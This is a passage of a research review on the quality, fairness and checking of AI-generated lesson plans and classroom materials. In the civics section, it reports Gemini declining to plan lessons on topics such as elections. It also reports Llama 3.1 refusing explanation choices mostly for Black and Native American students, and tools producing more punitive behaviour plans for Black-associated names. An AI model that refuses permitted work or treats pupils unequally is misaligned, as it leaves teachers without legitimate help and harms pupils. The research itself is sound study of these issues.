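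The system with the fine-tuned model did worst. Reviewers disagreed with the key on three of its questions, found more than one right answer to two others and couldn't find the answer to five more in the story. Neither general model had a question with a wrong key or more than one right answer. Fine-tuning may not be the cause, because the model was very small (740 million weights) and wrote only the question, while Gemma-2 wrote the options. Leite and colleagues suspect that splitting the work caused the mismatch. Fine-tuning seemed to help with style. Eight of Gemma-2's well-formed questions were in Brazilian instead of European Portuguese, compared with one from the fine-tuned system.

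Published exams also contain wrong answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports two among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a US high school statistics exam, and none among 48 questions in two other exams. The researchers found them by rechecking every question where at most one language model's answer matched the key. This method would miss a wrong key that matched several models' answers.

Many teachers would otherwise get their lessons from an online marketplace. Trust and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of history teachers had used materials from Teachers Pay Teachers, a site where teachers sell resources to each other. Reviews have often rated the site's materials low to moderate in quality, and some found poor alignment with standards. A teacher who switches from this site to an AI generator may therefore lose little. But Trust and colleagues didn't rate any marketplace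 lessons, so their results for AI can't be compared directly with those reviews.

### Civics lessons that mostly ask for recall

Trust and colleagues examined 310 generated lesson plans containing 2,230 activities. In August 2024 they asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft Copilot to write plans for the 53 standards in Massachusetts' eighth-grade civics curriculum. Each chatbot got two prompts per standard, one asking for "a lesson plan" and one for "a highly interactive lesson plan". Gemini declined some topics, including elections.

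The researchers coded each activity using Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used list of six kinds of thinking.

| Level | What pupils do | Share of activities |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Recall facts or listen to a presentation | 45% |
| Understand | Explain ideas | 21% |
| Apply | Use given information, as in a role play | 24% |
| Analyse | Compare sources or relate events | 4% |
| Evaluate | Justify a judgement | 1% |
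| Create | Produce something original | 4% |

They also looked for the histories and perspectives of marginalised groups, using a scale by the education researcher James Banks. At its lowest level, "contributions", a lesson mentions notable people or holidays. An "additive" lesson includes more diverse content but keeps the usual account. In "transformation", pupils study events as different groups experienced them, and in "social action" they act on a problem. About 94% of the activities had no such content. Nearly all the others were additive. Four were at the contributions level, one was at transformation and none were at social action. In plans on the Civil War and civil rights, the chatbots covered the constitutional amendments but left out activists such as Frederick Douglass and Ida B. Wells. An omission like this is easy to miss because everything on the page is correct.

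A high share of recall isn't necessarily a fault. The shares count activities, not minutes, so a five-minute warm-up counts as much as a half-hour debate. The coding was also strict in places. Debates on assigned positions, for example, counted only as "apply". And a plan on the structure of state government doesn't need diverse history in every activity. Without human-written plans coded the same way, the study can't show that the chatbots did worse than teachers.

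In Gemini's plans, 85% of the homework and extension sections reached the top three levels of Bloom's taxonomy, compared with 9% of class activities. Part of the gap comes from the coding method, which rated a section with several optional tasks by its most demanding one. But pupils who never reach the extension would miss most of the demanding work.

These results came from old models and short prompts that named a topic but no age group, lesson length or kind of thinking. Trust and colleagues chose the prompts after asking ten local history teachers what they would type. Most wrote similarly broad requests, and only two said they would ask for a revision. So the prompts probably represent hurried use fairly well, but not what the models could do.

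Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson made little difference. The request cut recall activities from 61% to 43% in Gemini's plans, but the share of activities that had pupils create something fell slightly, from 9% to 8%. Copilot's results barely changed. A role play can be interactive without requiring any analysis, so a better test would ask for analysis directly. The study of inquiry-based biology lessons did something close to this with GPT-4o, and many plans still scored poorly.

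It is harder to tell how much the models' age matters, because nobody seems to have repeated the civics study with current ones. Current models would probably do much better when asked for analysis or for particular perspectives. It is less clear whether they would include these unprompted, since nothing in a plain request would steer them away from a typical lesson plan.

### Better prompts for the same model

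Lin and colleagues' study of tutor-training lessons supports the objection's point about prompts. They used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with retrieved research papers and no fine-tuning. The lessons covered three topics, including how to get students to turn on their cameras in online sessions. For each topic, the model wrote the lesson in a single stage, then again in two, three, four and five stages. When it wrote in several stages, the prompt for each later part included the earlier parts.

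Two experienced maths tutors scored the 15 lessons on 17 yes-or-no criteria, with good agreement (kappa of 0.72). Lessons written in one go averaged 10.7 out of 17, those written in three stages averaged 14.7, and those written in five stages averaged 13.3. With only three lessons per method, a difference as small as the one between three and five stages could be due to chance.

The model was better at form than substance. All 15 lessons had well-structured scenarios in plain language and included examples. Only six gave advice well grounded in teaching theory, and only five had clearly written instruction sections.

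The two designers who had written lessons on the same topics answered open questions about the three-stage lessons instead of using the rubric. They knew that a model had written the lessons. They thought the scenarios were good and would save time, but they criticised the quiz feedback. It explained why the right answer was right but said little about why the other options were wrong, which a trainee who picks one of them needs to know. Nobody scored the human-written lessons on the rubric, so the study can't show how much the two sets differed in quality.

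One learning objective in a lesson written in one go was "Describe how learners will interpret or explain the tutoring strategy." It is worded like an objective, but it reads more like a note to the lesson's author than something a new tutor should be able to do.

### The Alpha School case

Alpha School is a US network of private schools where pupils spend about two hours a day learning academic subjects from software. Its staff don't plan lessons. In 2026, 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* reported, based on leaked documents and former employees' accounts, that Alpha was generating faulty lesson plans with AI. According to the company's own documents, the plans sometimes did "more harm than good". Walker (2026), in *AI School Praised by McMahon Reportedly Does “More Harm Than Good”*, quotes an internal assessment that called the accuracy of the AI's content "a concern".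 The 404 Media reporter also described illogical multiple-choice questions in an interview for WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026).

Alpha told WBUR that it "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" about its platform, privacy practices and use of AI. In the published statement, Alpha doesn't discuss any particular lesson or the internal documents.

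Little is public about how Alpha made the faulty lessons. According to *The Broken Record*, Second Breakfast's commentary on the investigation, Alpha used language models to write reading assignments and exercises. 404 Media reports that the company also copied material from other online courses without permission to train its own AI. The training may or may not have involved fine-tuning.

In *Incept*, the contractor AE Studio reports that it delivered 595 language arts lessons for grades 3 to 8 to Alpha in 2025, using GPT-5 and automated checks. It generated more than a million quiz questions, rejected 93.5% of them and kept 66,413. It doesn't mention fine-tuning. AE Studio also reports meeting a 30 June deadline for 93% of the content, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, so an earlier model may have written much of it.

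No public evidence links AE Studio's lessons to the faulty ones in the leaked documents. The number of faulty lessons, the model that wrote them and the number of pupils who used them are also unknown. The case is evidence that a company can produce seriously flawed lessons and recognise the problem internally, but it provides no error rate.

### One fault in many classrooms

*Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) reports that Alpha's school network has about 1,500 pupils and that more than 2,600 others use its platform in public schools. An error in a system used this widely can reach many more pupils than a single teacher's error.

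Suppose 1,000 teachers each write their own quiz, with a 5% chance of a wrong key. About 50 classes will get one, and the number will rarely be below 36 or above 64. If all 1,000 teachers use a single shared quiz with the same 5% risk, the expected number is still 50, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. A generator falls somewhere between these cases. It may write a new quiz for each teacher, but it uses the same weights and standing instructions every time. For *n* classes, each with a risk *p*, the variance in the number affected is

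*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between one class getting the error and another getting it. With independent errors (ρ = 0), the standard deviation is about 7 classes. A correlation of just 0.1 raises it to about 69.

Generated errors seem to repeat. In the statistics feedback, the model made no errors on 13 of the 38 tasks, but it misread the scale of the same kind of variable 30 times. Less harmful patterns repeat too. Gemini suggested that pupils "create their own hypothetical scenario" in 15 of its civics plans. If a developer fine-tunes a model on lessons that share a mistake, every school using the model is exposed to the mistake.

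A repeated error can also be harder to recognise. Two teachers who write their own answer keys usually make different mistakes, so comparing the keys reveals them, but if both use the same generator, they may get the same wrong answer and take the match as confirmation. Textbooks also repeat their errors in every copy, but readers can report a page number. A generator can word the same misconception differently each time, so a developer may not realise that several complaints have one cause.

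On the other hand, a developer can update shared software across classrooms at once, as Carl Hendrick, a learning scientist at Alpha, argues in Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids*. AE Studio reports that it could regenerate all the videos for a school grade in three days. If the fault is in a fine-tuned model's weights, the developer may need to retrain the model or add a check that blocks the error. Neither fix changes worksheets that teachers have already downloaded.

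## Which pupils bear the risks, and which might gain?

A flawed lesson generator can serve some pupils worse than others. The lessons it was trained on may come from countries or kinds of school unlike theirs, or be written in other languages. It may write something different when a teacher mentions a pupil's race, first language or disability. Its differentiated versions, meant for pupils who find a lesson hard, may require less thinking instead of providing more help. And some schools have fewer experienced teachers to correct the material.

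Controlled experiments show that language models change their explanations and feedback when only the description of the pupil changes. Most of these experiments tested general models from 2024 and 2025 that were prompted rather than fine-tuned, and they measured the models' wording, not how much pupils learned. Pupils whose teachers have few other planning resources probably have the most to gain, though the evidence for this comes mainly from teachers' ratings and usage records.

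### Training lessons from other classrooms

A model fine-tuned on lessons for a single year group tends to plan for a single year group. Burgess (2026), in *Teachers-in-the-Lead*, describes how easily developers can overlook mixed-grade classes. Taleemabad, a Pakistani education technology company, had assumed that most teachers taught one grade at a time. After a month in schools, its staff found teachers handling two, three or even five grades in one room. More than 85% of schools in Punjab teach this way.

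Language can cause a similar mismatch. Rwanda has required primary schools to teach in English since 2019, but a 2018 study found that only 38% of the teachers likely to be affected had a working knowledge of it. The education organisation Rising Academies expected Rwandan teachers to plan lessons with Tari, its WhatsApp assistant. The teachers mostly used it for help with English, and some rehearsed their pronunciation before pupils arrived. Between 30% and 40% of conversations with Tari now include a translation request. If a generator writes lesson plans only in fluent English, these teachers could struggle to deliver them.

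Content can also suit some pupils in a country better than others, as with the civics plans that left out the histories of marginalised groups. Fine-tuning on local material may help, as it seemed to with the European Portuguese reading questions.

### Common Sense Media's tests

In an August 2025 assessment, Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, rated four AI assistants for teachers a "Moderate Risk" overall: Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool.

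Its most widely reported test concerned behaviour plans, not lessons. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), researchers gave Gemini and MagicSchool the same prompt about a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, and changed only the name. They ran it 50 times with names associated with white pupils and 50 times with names associated with Black pupils, with equal numbers of male and female names.

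As a group, the plans for the Black-associated names were more punitive. Gemini's plan for Annie included "consistent non-escalating responses" and positive reinforcement. Its plan for Lakeesha included "immediate" responses to aggression. Its plan for Kareem included defining expectations and teaching replacement behaviours, but did not mention positive reinforcement.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so three examples prove little by themselves. The finding depends on the pattern across all the runs, and Chalkbeat gives no figure for the size of the difference. Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the finding, but Google switched off the Classroom shortcut for generating behaviour strategies while it did more testing. MagicSchool said it already tells teachers not to enter pupils' names.

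A teacher usually sees one plan for one pupil, so would have little chance of noticing such a pattern. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who leads Common Sense Media's AI programmes, says the plans for Black-associated names looked "pretty good" when he read them one at a time. He saw the differences only when he compared the whole set with the plans for white-associated names.

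The researchers found problems in lesson content too. CSBA's *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants* reports that when they asked Khanmigo and MagicSchool about the false claim that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Ohio, neither tool pointed out that it was false. Both suggested lessons linking the claim to economic conditions and food insecurity among Haitians. Any pupil could leave such a lesson misinformed, and a Haitian pupil would also have to sit through a lesson that treated a false claim about Haitians as true.

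### Changing only the description of the pupil

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) used a larger and more open test. They had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models comment on 600 persuasive essays by US eighth graders. They kept each essay the same and added one sentence about the pupil, such as "The student has a learning disability designation."

When the sentence described an English learner, the models commented more on spelling, verbs and vocabulary, and less on evidence and argument. For a pupil with a learning disability, they used words such as "easier", "shorter" and "simpler" more often. They praised Black pupils' essays as "powerful", a word they used for no other group, and were less likely to tell these pupils that a claim needed evidence.

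To measure the change, Tan and colleagues identified the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each description. They then calculated what share of the feedback those words made up, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic.

| Description added | Typical words, without the description | Typical words, with it |
|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% |
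| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% |

Some increase was inevitable because the researchers picked the words for being more common in that same feedback, so the words are better evidence of a problem than the percentages. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions, which may help explain why two companies could not reproduce Common Sense Media's result.

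Explanations change as well as feedback. Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, had four models explain mathematics and science problems to students with invented profiles, 100 from India and 100 from the United States. They scored the explanations with readability formulas, which give a US school grade. On problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged:

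- 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones;
- 11.23 for high-income American students and 10.62 for low-income ones;
- 11.33 for American students without a disability and 10.57 for those with one.

Three of the models also gave simpler explanations to Indian students who had been taught in Hindi or a regional language. Caste and race made no significant difference in most conditions. But disadvantages added up, and the gap between the most and least privileged combinations reached 2.55 grades. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave disabled students in India more complex explanations, reversing the pattern for disability.

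An explanation written at a lower reading grade isn't always worse. Gupta and colleagues print two explanations of the same electrical circuit, one at grade 18.7 for a wealthy student at an elite college and one at grade 8.4 for a disabled, low-income student from a rural area. The simpler one used much of its limited length on basic definitions. But both contain the same physics mistake, which is to subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. The correct figure for this alternating-current circuit is about 173 volts.

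An earlier study, *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024), also found the largest differences for income and disability and the smallest for race and sex. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student in terms of trading apples for oranges, and to a high-income student in terms of international business.

Weissburg and colleagues also had models choose from ready-made explanations at several levels, much as a retrieval system might. GPT-4o tended to pick harder texts for disabled students than for others. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose in more than 90% of cases involving Black or Native American students, and in less than 20% of cases for every other group. So using human-written material doesn't remove the problem if a model decides which students receive which version.

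### Is a different response always unfair?

Teachers mention a pupil's needs because they want the material to change. A pupil learning English may benefit from help with verbs, and Gupta and colleagues accept that simpler English can help people with limited proficiency. Human teachers also have biases. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially white teachers, over-praised minority pupils and held back criticism. None of these experiments tested whether the altered material taught pupils less.

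The objection is weaker when the model has evidence of what the pupil can do, such as the pupil's essay in the feedback experiment. If the essay's main weakness was unsupported claims, the pupil's label was a poor reason for the model to comment on capital letters instead.

Describing students concretely seems to reduce bias. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), vague descriptions of students produced nearly three times as much bias as concrete measures. A teacher planning a lesson could therefore write "adds the sides correctly but confuses area with perimeter" instead of "low-achieving". The same study found very little bias in GPT-5.2, which is newer than the models in the feedback and explanation experiments. However, the study tested educational advice, not lessons.

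These experiments also provide little evidence about teaching in other languages. Gupta and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, including those about students educated in Hindi, so their results show how models respond when a student is described that way, but not how good a Hindi lesson would be.

### Unequal treatment after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reduce one gap between pupils and widen another. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with TutorRL-7B, a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to tutor. Each model tutored a simulated pupil on the same problems, and only the description of the pupil changed. A judge model scored the tutor on five measures, such as whether it recognised mistakes and gave the pupil a next step.

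For each measure, the researchers compared the paired conversations and ranked the differences by size. If W⁺ is the sum of the ranks where one group received the higher score and W⁻ is the sum where the other did, then

r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻).

An r of zero means the two groups have equal shares of the rank total. If r is 0.14, one group has 57% and the other 43%. Zhao and colleagues treat 0.10 as large enough to matter in practice.

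| Gap between pupils | Subject | Before tutoring training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language, average of five measures | Mathematics | 0.069 | 0.144 |
| First language, average of five measures | Chemistry | 0.114 | 0.177 |
| First language, average of five measures | Physics | 0.081 | 0.137 |
| All descriptions, tone of corrections only | Physics | 0.294 | 0.163 |

The gap between native English speakers and other pupils grew in all three subjects, while the gap in the tone of corrections shrank. The published averages don't include the direction of each gap, so they don't show which pupils the tutor served better. The pupil was another language model, which may not make mistakes or ask for help as a child would.

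This result comes from tutoring conversations, but it suggests that developers who fine-tune a lesson generator should repeat the fairness tests rather than rely on the original model's results. Switching to a stronger model may not be enough either, since GPT-5-mini had a first-language gap of 0.206 in physics.

### Easier work or more help?

Teachers often ask for a version of a lesson for pupils who are behind. A generator can make the task easier, or it can keep the task and add support. *Can AI Tools Transform Low-Demand Math Tasks?* (2026) describes a guide that sorts mathematics tasks by cognitive demand, meaning the kind of thinking they require. At the lower levels, pupils recall a fact or follow a familiar procedure, while at the higher levels they connect a procedure to its meaning or work out an approach themselves. Dividing 3 by 8 to get 0.375 is a routine procedure, but using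 a 10-by-10 grid to find ⅜ as a decimal and a percentage requires pupils to connect all three forms.

A small change in wording can change a task's level of cognitive demand. *Baseline Performance of AI Tools in Classifying Cognitive Demand of Mathematical Tasks* (2026) includes two versions of one problem. Asking pupils to explain how they made their decision keeps the demand high, while telling them to set up a proportion makes it low.

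For a lesson on why two rectangles with the same area can have different perimeters, a generator asked for an easier version might produce a worksheet with the instruction "Add the four sides of each rectangle" and no question that requires an explanation. In a supported version, pupils would get 12 square tiles, see one finished rectangle with a perimeter of 16, and build another with a different perimeter. They could then explain the difference by completing the sentence "The perimeter changed because…"

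Supports like these also suit many pupils with special needs. *FACET* (2026), a paper on an AI system for differentiated teaching, lists worked examples, step-by-step guidance and partly completed diagrams as ways to help pupils with dyslexia work towards solving problems independently. Generating them takes little of a teacher's time, so a good generator could give these pupils help they now often lack.

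Reading level raises the same issue. A model fine-tuned to write at a chosen level can give pupils a text they can read now, but pupils who get only easier texts may never learn to read harder ones. Torney told Prothero that struggling readers given easier texts for a whole school year won't make progress towards texts for their own grade. He based this warning on experience, not on measurements of AI tools' effects. Oak's head of curriculum design has similar doubts about worksheets at several levels of difficulty.

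Formal plans for pupils with disabilities carry more risk, because they can shape a pupil's schooling for a year or more. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises against generating them with AI, because the plans draw on information collected from many sources over a long time, and the tools work from very little of it.

### How an average score can hide a gap

A generator's average rubric score depends mostly on the lessons it writes most often. The invented scores below are out of 3.

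| Lessons written for | Share of test lessons | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils with no stated need | 80% | 2.20 | 2.50 |
| English learners | 15% | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| Pupils with dyslexia | 5% | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| All pupils | 100% | 2.20 | 2.35 |

The average rises by 0.15, so the developer might release the new model, although its lessons have become worse for two groups. Even if the score for pupils with dyslexia fell from 3 to 0, the average would drop by only 0.15. Reinforcement learning that rewards the average score would penalize that fall only slightly.

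Reporting each group separately would reveal the gap if the test included enough lessons. In a test of 200, only ten would be for pupils with dyslexia. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the margin of error for the average of those ten is about 0.37. A developer could instead write 100 requests and submit each one twice, changing only the description of the pupil. The rubric must also cover whether both versions require the same thinking. Otherwise, the worksheet that only has pupils add sides could earn full marks for being accessible.

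### Pupils of less experienced teachers

A faulty lesson does more harm when the teacher is less likely to correct it. Suppose 10% of lessons contain a serious error. If experienced teachers catch 80% of these errors and new teachers catch 40%, errors reach pupils in 2% of experienced teachers' lessons and 6% of new teachers' lessons.

New teachers may also benefit most from a sound plan. EdTech Hub, an international research partnership, evaluated AI-generated lesson plans in Islamabad's public primary schools in 2024 and 2025. It found this kind of benefit for new teachers and some resistance from experienced ones. Pakistan's education ministry had introduced the plans with Taleemabad through a programme called NIETE, which also included digital training and classroom coaching. The programme reached 341 schools, 4,044 teachers and nearly 98,000 pupils.

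Taleemabad (2025) explains that its software scans a textbook, AI models draft plans and questions for each learning objective, and experts review every draft before teachers receive it. This process cut the time needed to convert a textbook from 18 months to six. The company doesn't name the models or mention fine-tuning, so the evaluation is evidence about AI drafts with expert review, not about a fine-tuned generator working alone.

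Before the programme, teachers relied almost entirely on the textbook, and the quality of their plans varied widely. EdTech Hub evaluated the new plans using several methods, including teachers' views and platform data, and found that they were more consistent and saved preparation time. Newer teachers particularly valued the step-by-step support. Taleemabad says the evaluation found that 65% of teachers rated its classroom activities as high quality, compared with 38% for their own.

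High ratings didn't always lead to regular use. About 85% of teachers in the programme (3,423) opened at least three plans, but three is very few for a school year. Experienced teachers found the scripts restrictive, and many changed or abandoned plans that clashed with exam timetables. EdTech Hub also found the plans weak in differentiation and conceptual depth, so the highest- and lowest-attaining pupils may have gained least.

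The evaluation's published summary gives no test results for pupils. The programme itself reports a gain of 0.18 SD in a draft report (NIETE, 2026), based on 4,796 pupils in 61 schools. That report examines teacher certification, so it can't show how much the lesson plans contributed.

Even so, the fair comparison for these schools is a teacher working from the textbook alone. A generated plan with a dull activity might be worse than an expert's lesson in a well-staffed school, but better than an improvised lesson for three grades at once. Taleemabad's newer tool, Lesson Genie, writes plans for mixed-grade classes in Urdu and English and sends them over WhatsApp. Teachers had said they spent about an hour a day on planning. Burgess reports that Lesson Genie drafts a plan in one or two minutes, and the teacher then reviews it. Teachers rated its features for mixed-grade classes 4.2 out of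 5.

Lesson Genie sometimes wrote a plan for the wrong lesson because page numbers differed between textbooks. Teachers reported the problem, and Taleemabad added a way to check the page with a photograph. In about 100 days, 200 teachers generated 514 plans, an average of fewer than three each, so they were evidently still using something else for most of their lessons.

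## What does teacher review catch and miss?

Teachers are good at catching visible faults, such as a picture with the wrong number of objects, and at judging whether a lesson suits their class. They are less reliable at catching errors in fluent, plausible text. In experiments with known errors, participants often missed or accepted about half of them. Most participants were students, trainee teachers or members of the public, and none of the experiments asked experienced teachers to check a whole generated lesson.

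### Why developers rely on teachers

A teacher knows the subject well enough to recognise a wrong explanation and the class well enough to tell when an activity won't work. She is also responsible for what she teaches. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, business school professor Rigissa Megalokonomou describes the standard reassurance about AI as "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work".

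Teacher review catches a fault only if the teacher has time to check, notices the fault, and trusts her own judgement over the model's. Suppose a generated worksheet asks for the average speed of a cyclist who rides 12 km to a lake at 12 km/h and rides back at 6 km/h. The answer key averages the two speeds and gives 9 km/h. But the cyclist covers 24 km in three hours, so the right answer is 8 km/h. A busy teacher may not check the answer. Another may average the speeds herself and agree with the key. A third may get 8, see a neat worked solution for 9, and decide she made a mistake.

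### Time to check and repair

For *When the prompting stops*, Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson (2025) interviewed 57 secondary school teachers in Sweden and Australia about their use of AI. The teachers put a lot of work into reviewing and repairing what the tools produced, and sometimes redid it completely.

Much of this work had little to do with factual accuracy. Duggan, in *Teachers spend ‘ironic’ amount of time re-working AI material*, reports that teachers were often trying to predict how a particular class would respond to the material. Others were adapting it to a local course. A legal studies teacher in the Australian state of Victoria found that AI-written exam questions used instruction words that never appear in the real exam. Victoria's definition of the principles of justice also leaves out rights, which many other countries include. A reviewer from outside the state could easily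 have missed both faults.

These repairs reduce the time that AI saves. If a lesson takes an hour to write and a generator drafts it in two minutes, the teacher saves 58 minutes only if she uses the draft without reading it. If she spends 15 minutes working through the questions and 25 adapting the activities, she saves 18. Selwyn and colleagues argue that claims about labour-saving AI overlook this work. But interviews can't show how many minutes this work takes, and teachers also adapt lessons from textbooks and colleagues.

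Some teachers have much less time for checking than others. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan. One government school teacher had classes of 50 to 70 pupils and lost about a month of lessons to duties such as polio campaigns and elections. He predicted how colleagues who came back to such a backlog and turned to AI would use it: "We won't even consider whether the effect is negative or positive." His own use of AI was cautious. Four of the five private school teachers described strong support from their schools, such as training or planning software, but none of the six government school teachers did.

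Teachers may skip the check even when they have enough time. In *Addicted to AI?*, a survey of trainee teachers, a third admitted to skipping it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it.

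### Faults that teachers notice

Teacher review works well when a fault is easy to see and fix. In *When Should Teachers Control AI Generation for Mathematics Visuals?* (2026), teachers used AI to make pictures for maths lessons. Only 11 of 90 pictures had the right number of objects when teachers could only give instructions beforehand, compared with 91 of 93 when they could correct the picture afterwards. But counting objects is easier than checking an average speed, and the tool let teachers make the correction directly.

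A written standard also helps. One computer science teacher in Punjab generated a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the set textbook. He still uses AI to write tests, but he checks each one against the textbook. Farooq and colleagues found that teachers were most willing to hand over work that they could check against something outside the model, such as a textbook or a marking scheme. None of the 13 teachers let AI draft a lesson's learning objectives, because they judged the rest of the lesson against them.

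The teacher still has to know the topic. A science teacher with 17 years' experience used AI support to teach differentiation, an unfamiliar topic, and failed twice. The lesson worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook. Years of teaching experience may therefore be a poor guide to how well someone can review a particular lesson.

Rating criteria can direct teachers' attention to less obvious problems. In *Between scientific accuracy and technological innovation*, Gat, Usher and Barak (2026) had 60 science teachers generate questions with ChatGPT and rate them for accuracy, clarity and fit with the curriculum. The teachers rated simple questions highly but found conceptual gaps and vague wording in questions that required more thinking. The study had no list of known errors, so it can't show how many the teachers missed.

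Pupils sometimes notice faults that teachers miss. In *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026), teachers revised generated maths problems before pupils tried them. They questioned the choice of numbers 16 times and asked for clearer maths or different vocabulary 25 times. The researchers saw no teacher identify a mathematical error in a final version, but pupils left 18 comments about unclear maths, including "I couldn't figure out if it was a positive or negative". A teacher who already knows what a problem means may overlook an ambiguity that confuses a pupil.

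### Tests with known errors

To find out how many errors reviewers miss, researchers need material whose errors they already know. *VArsity* (2025) describes an exercise in which 30 engineering students looked for three errors in a solution by ChatGPT o1. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Together they found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%. Experienced teachers might do better, but the students knew they were looking for errors, and a teacher skimming a worksheet before class may not be looking for them.

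Reviewers don't always correct the faults they notice. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people reviewed text from a language model, some of which broke the requirements they were working to. They noticed the specific problem in 50% of the faulty responses, or 40% if the model had asked clarifying questions first, a difference that could be due to chance. They accepted the faulty paragraph 92% of the time when they hadn't noticed the problem and 24% of the time when they had. When they only suspected that something was wrong, they accepted it 90% of the time. A teacher with a vague doubt about the cyclist's speed would probably not change the answer key either, unless they worked it out.

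In *ChatGPT as a tool for posing of mathematical problems by prospective teachers*, Burgos and Tizón-Escamilla found that trainee teachers had similar difficulty identifying errors in ChatGPT's responses. Most of the problems the trainees finally proposed were unsuitable for their purpose. The style of the text may contribute. The cyclist's worked solution uses confident language and step-by-step reasoning, which *Evidence, trust, and objectivity with generative AI* notes can make an answer seem reliable even when it has no sound basis.

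### When the error is in plain sight

Teachers may leave an error uncorrected even when they have all the information they need to correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a pupil's five-part exercise, a mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which parts were correct.

The mark was always wrong. In one version, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. In the other, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly varied whether the mark was labelled as a colleague's or an AI system's. Each teacher then gave a mark of their own, and the researchers calculated

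fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, while one who fully corrected it had a gap of zero.

| Original mark of 5 | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds and locations. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by about 14%. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, though that estimate was much less precise.

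The gaps were large under both labels, averaging between 46% and 64% of what they would have been if every teacher had left the 5 unchanged. Some teachers may have had other reasons for their marks, such as rewarding effort, but the original mark seems to have influenced many of them, regardless of who had supposedly given it.

The extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was close to zero among science and maths teachers. Some of these differences could be due to chance. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left the harsh marks unchanged because they thought the AI was competent. This explanation is uncertain, because teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's on average, even for harsh marks.

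The experiment tested grading, so it is only indirect evidence about lesson review. The teachers didn't have to find the error, which is often the hardest part of checking a lesson. Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss visible grading errors are even less likely to catch subtler flaws in AI-written teaching materials. That is plausible, but a mark is partly a matter of opinion, and a teacher who defers to an AI about a mark might not defer about whether the cyclist's speed is 8 or 9 km/h.

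### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose 100 lessons each contain one serious error, and a reviewer catches 60% of such errors. Forty errors remain. If a second reviewer also catches 60%, and what he misses has nothing to do with what she misses, the share left is

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16,

or 16 errors. A third reviewer would reduce it to about six.

But reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose half the errors are obvious, such as a missing diagram, and each reviewer catches 90% of them. The other half are hidden, like the cyclist's speed, and each reviewer catches 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall. Two reviewers together miss 1% of the obvious errors (0.1 × 0.1) and 49% of the hidden ones (0.7 × 0.7), which leaves 25 errors out of 100 instead of 16. Adding a third reviewer would still leave about 17.

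Now suppose the second reviewer's job is instead to solve every question and check every fact. She catches 90% of the hidden errors but, because she pays little attention to the rest, only 30% of the obvious ones. She catches no more errors overall than the first reviewer, but together they miss only seven.

| Reviewers, each catching 60% of errors | Errors left out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 |
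| Two, with unrelated misses | 16 |
| Two, with the same blind spots | 25 |
| Two, with different strengths | 7 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a second reading of the same kind may catch fewer extra errors than expected. A person can also make the same mistake as the model. One of the engineering students solved the problem before reading ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer and then didn't know how to proceed.

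### Solving the questions first

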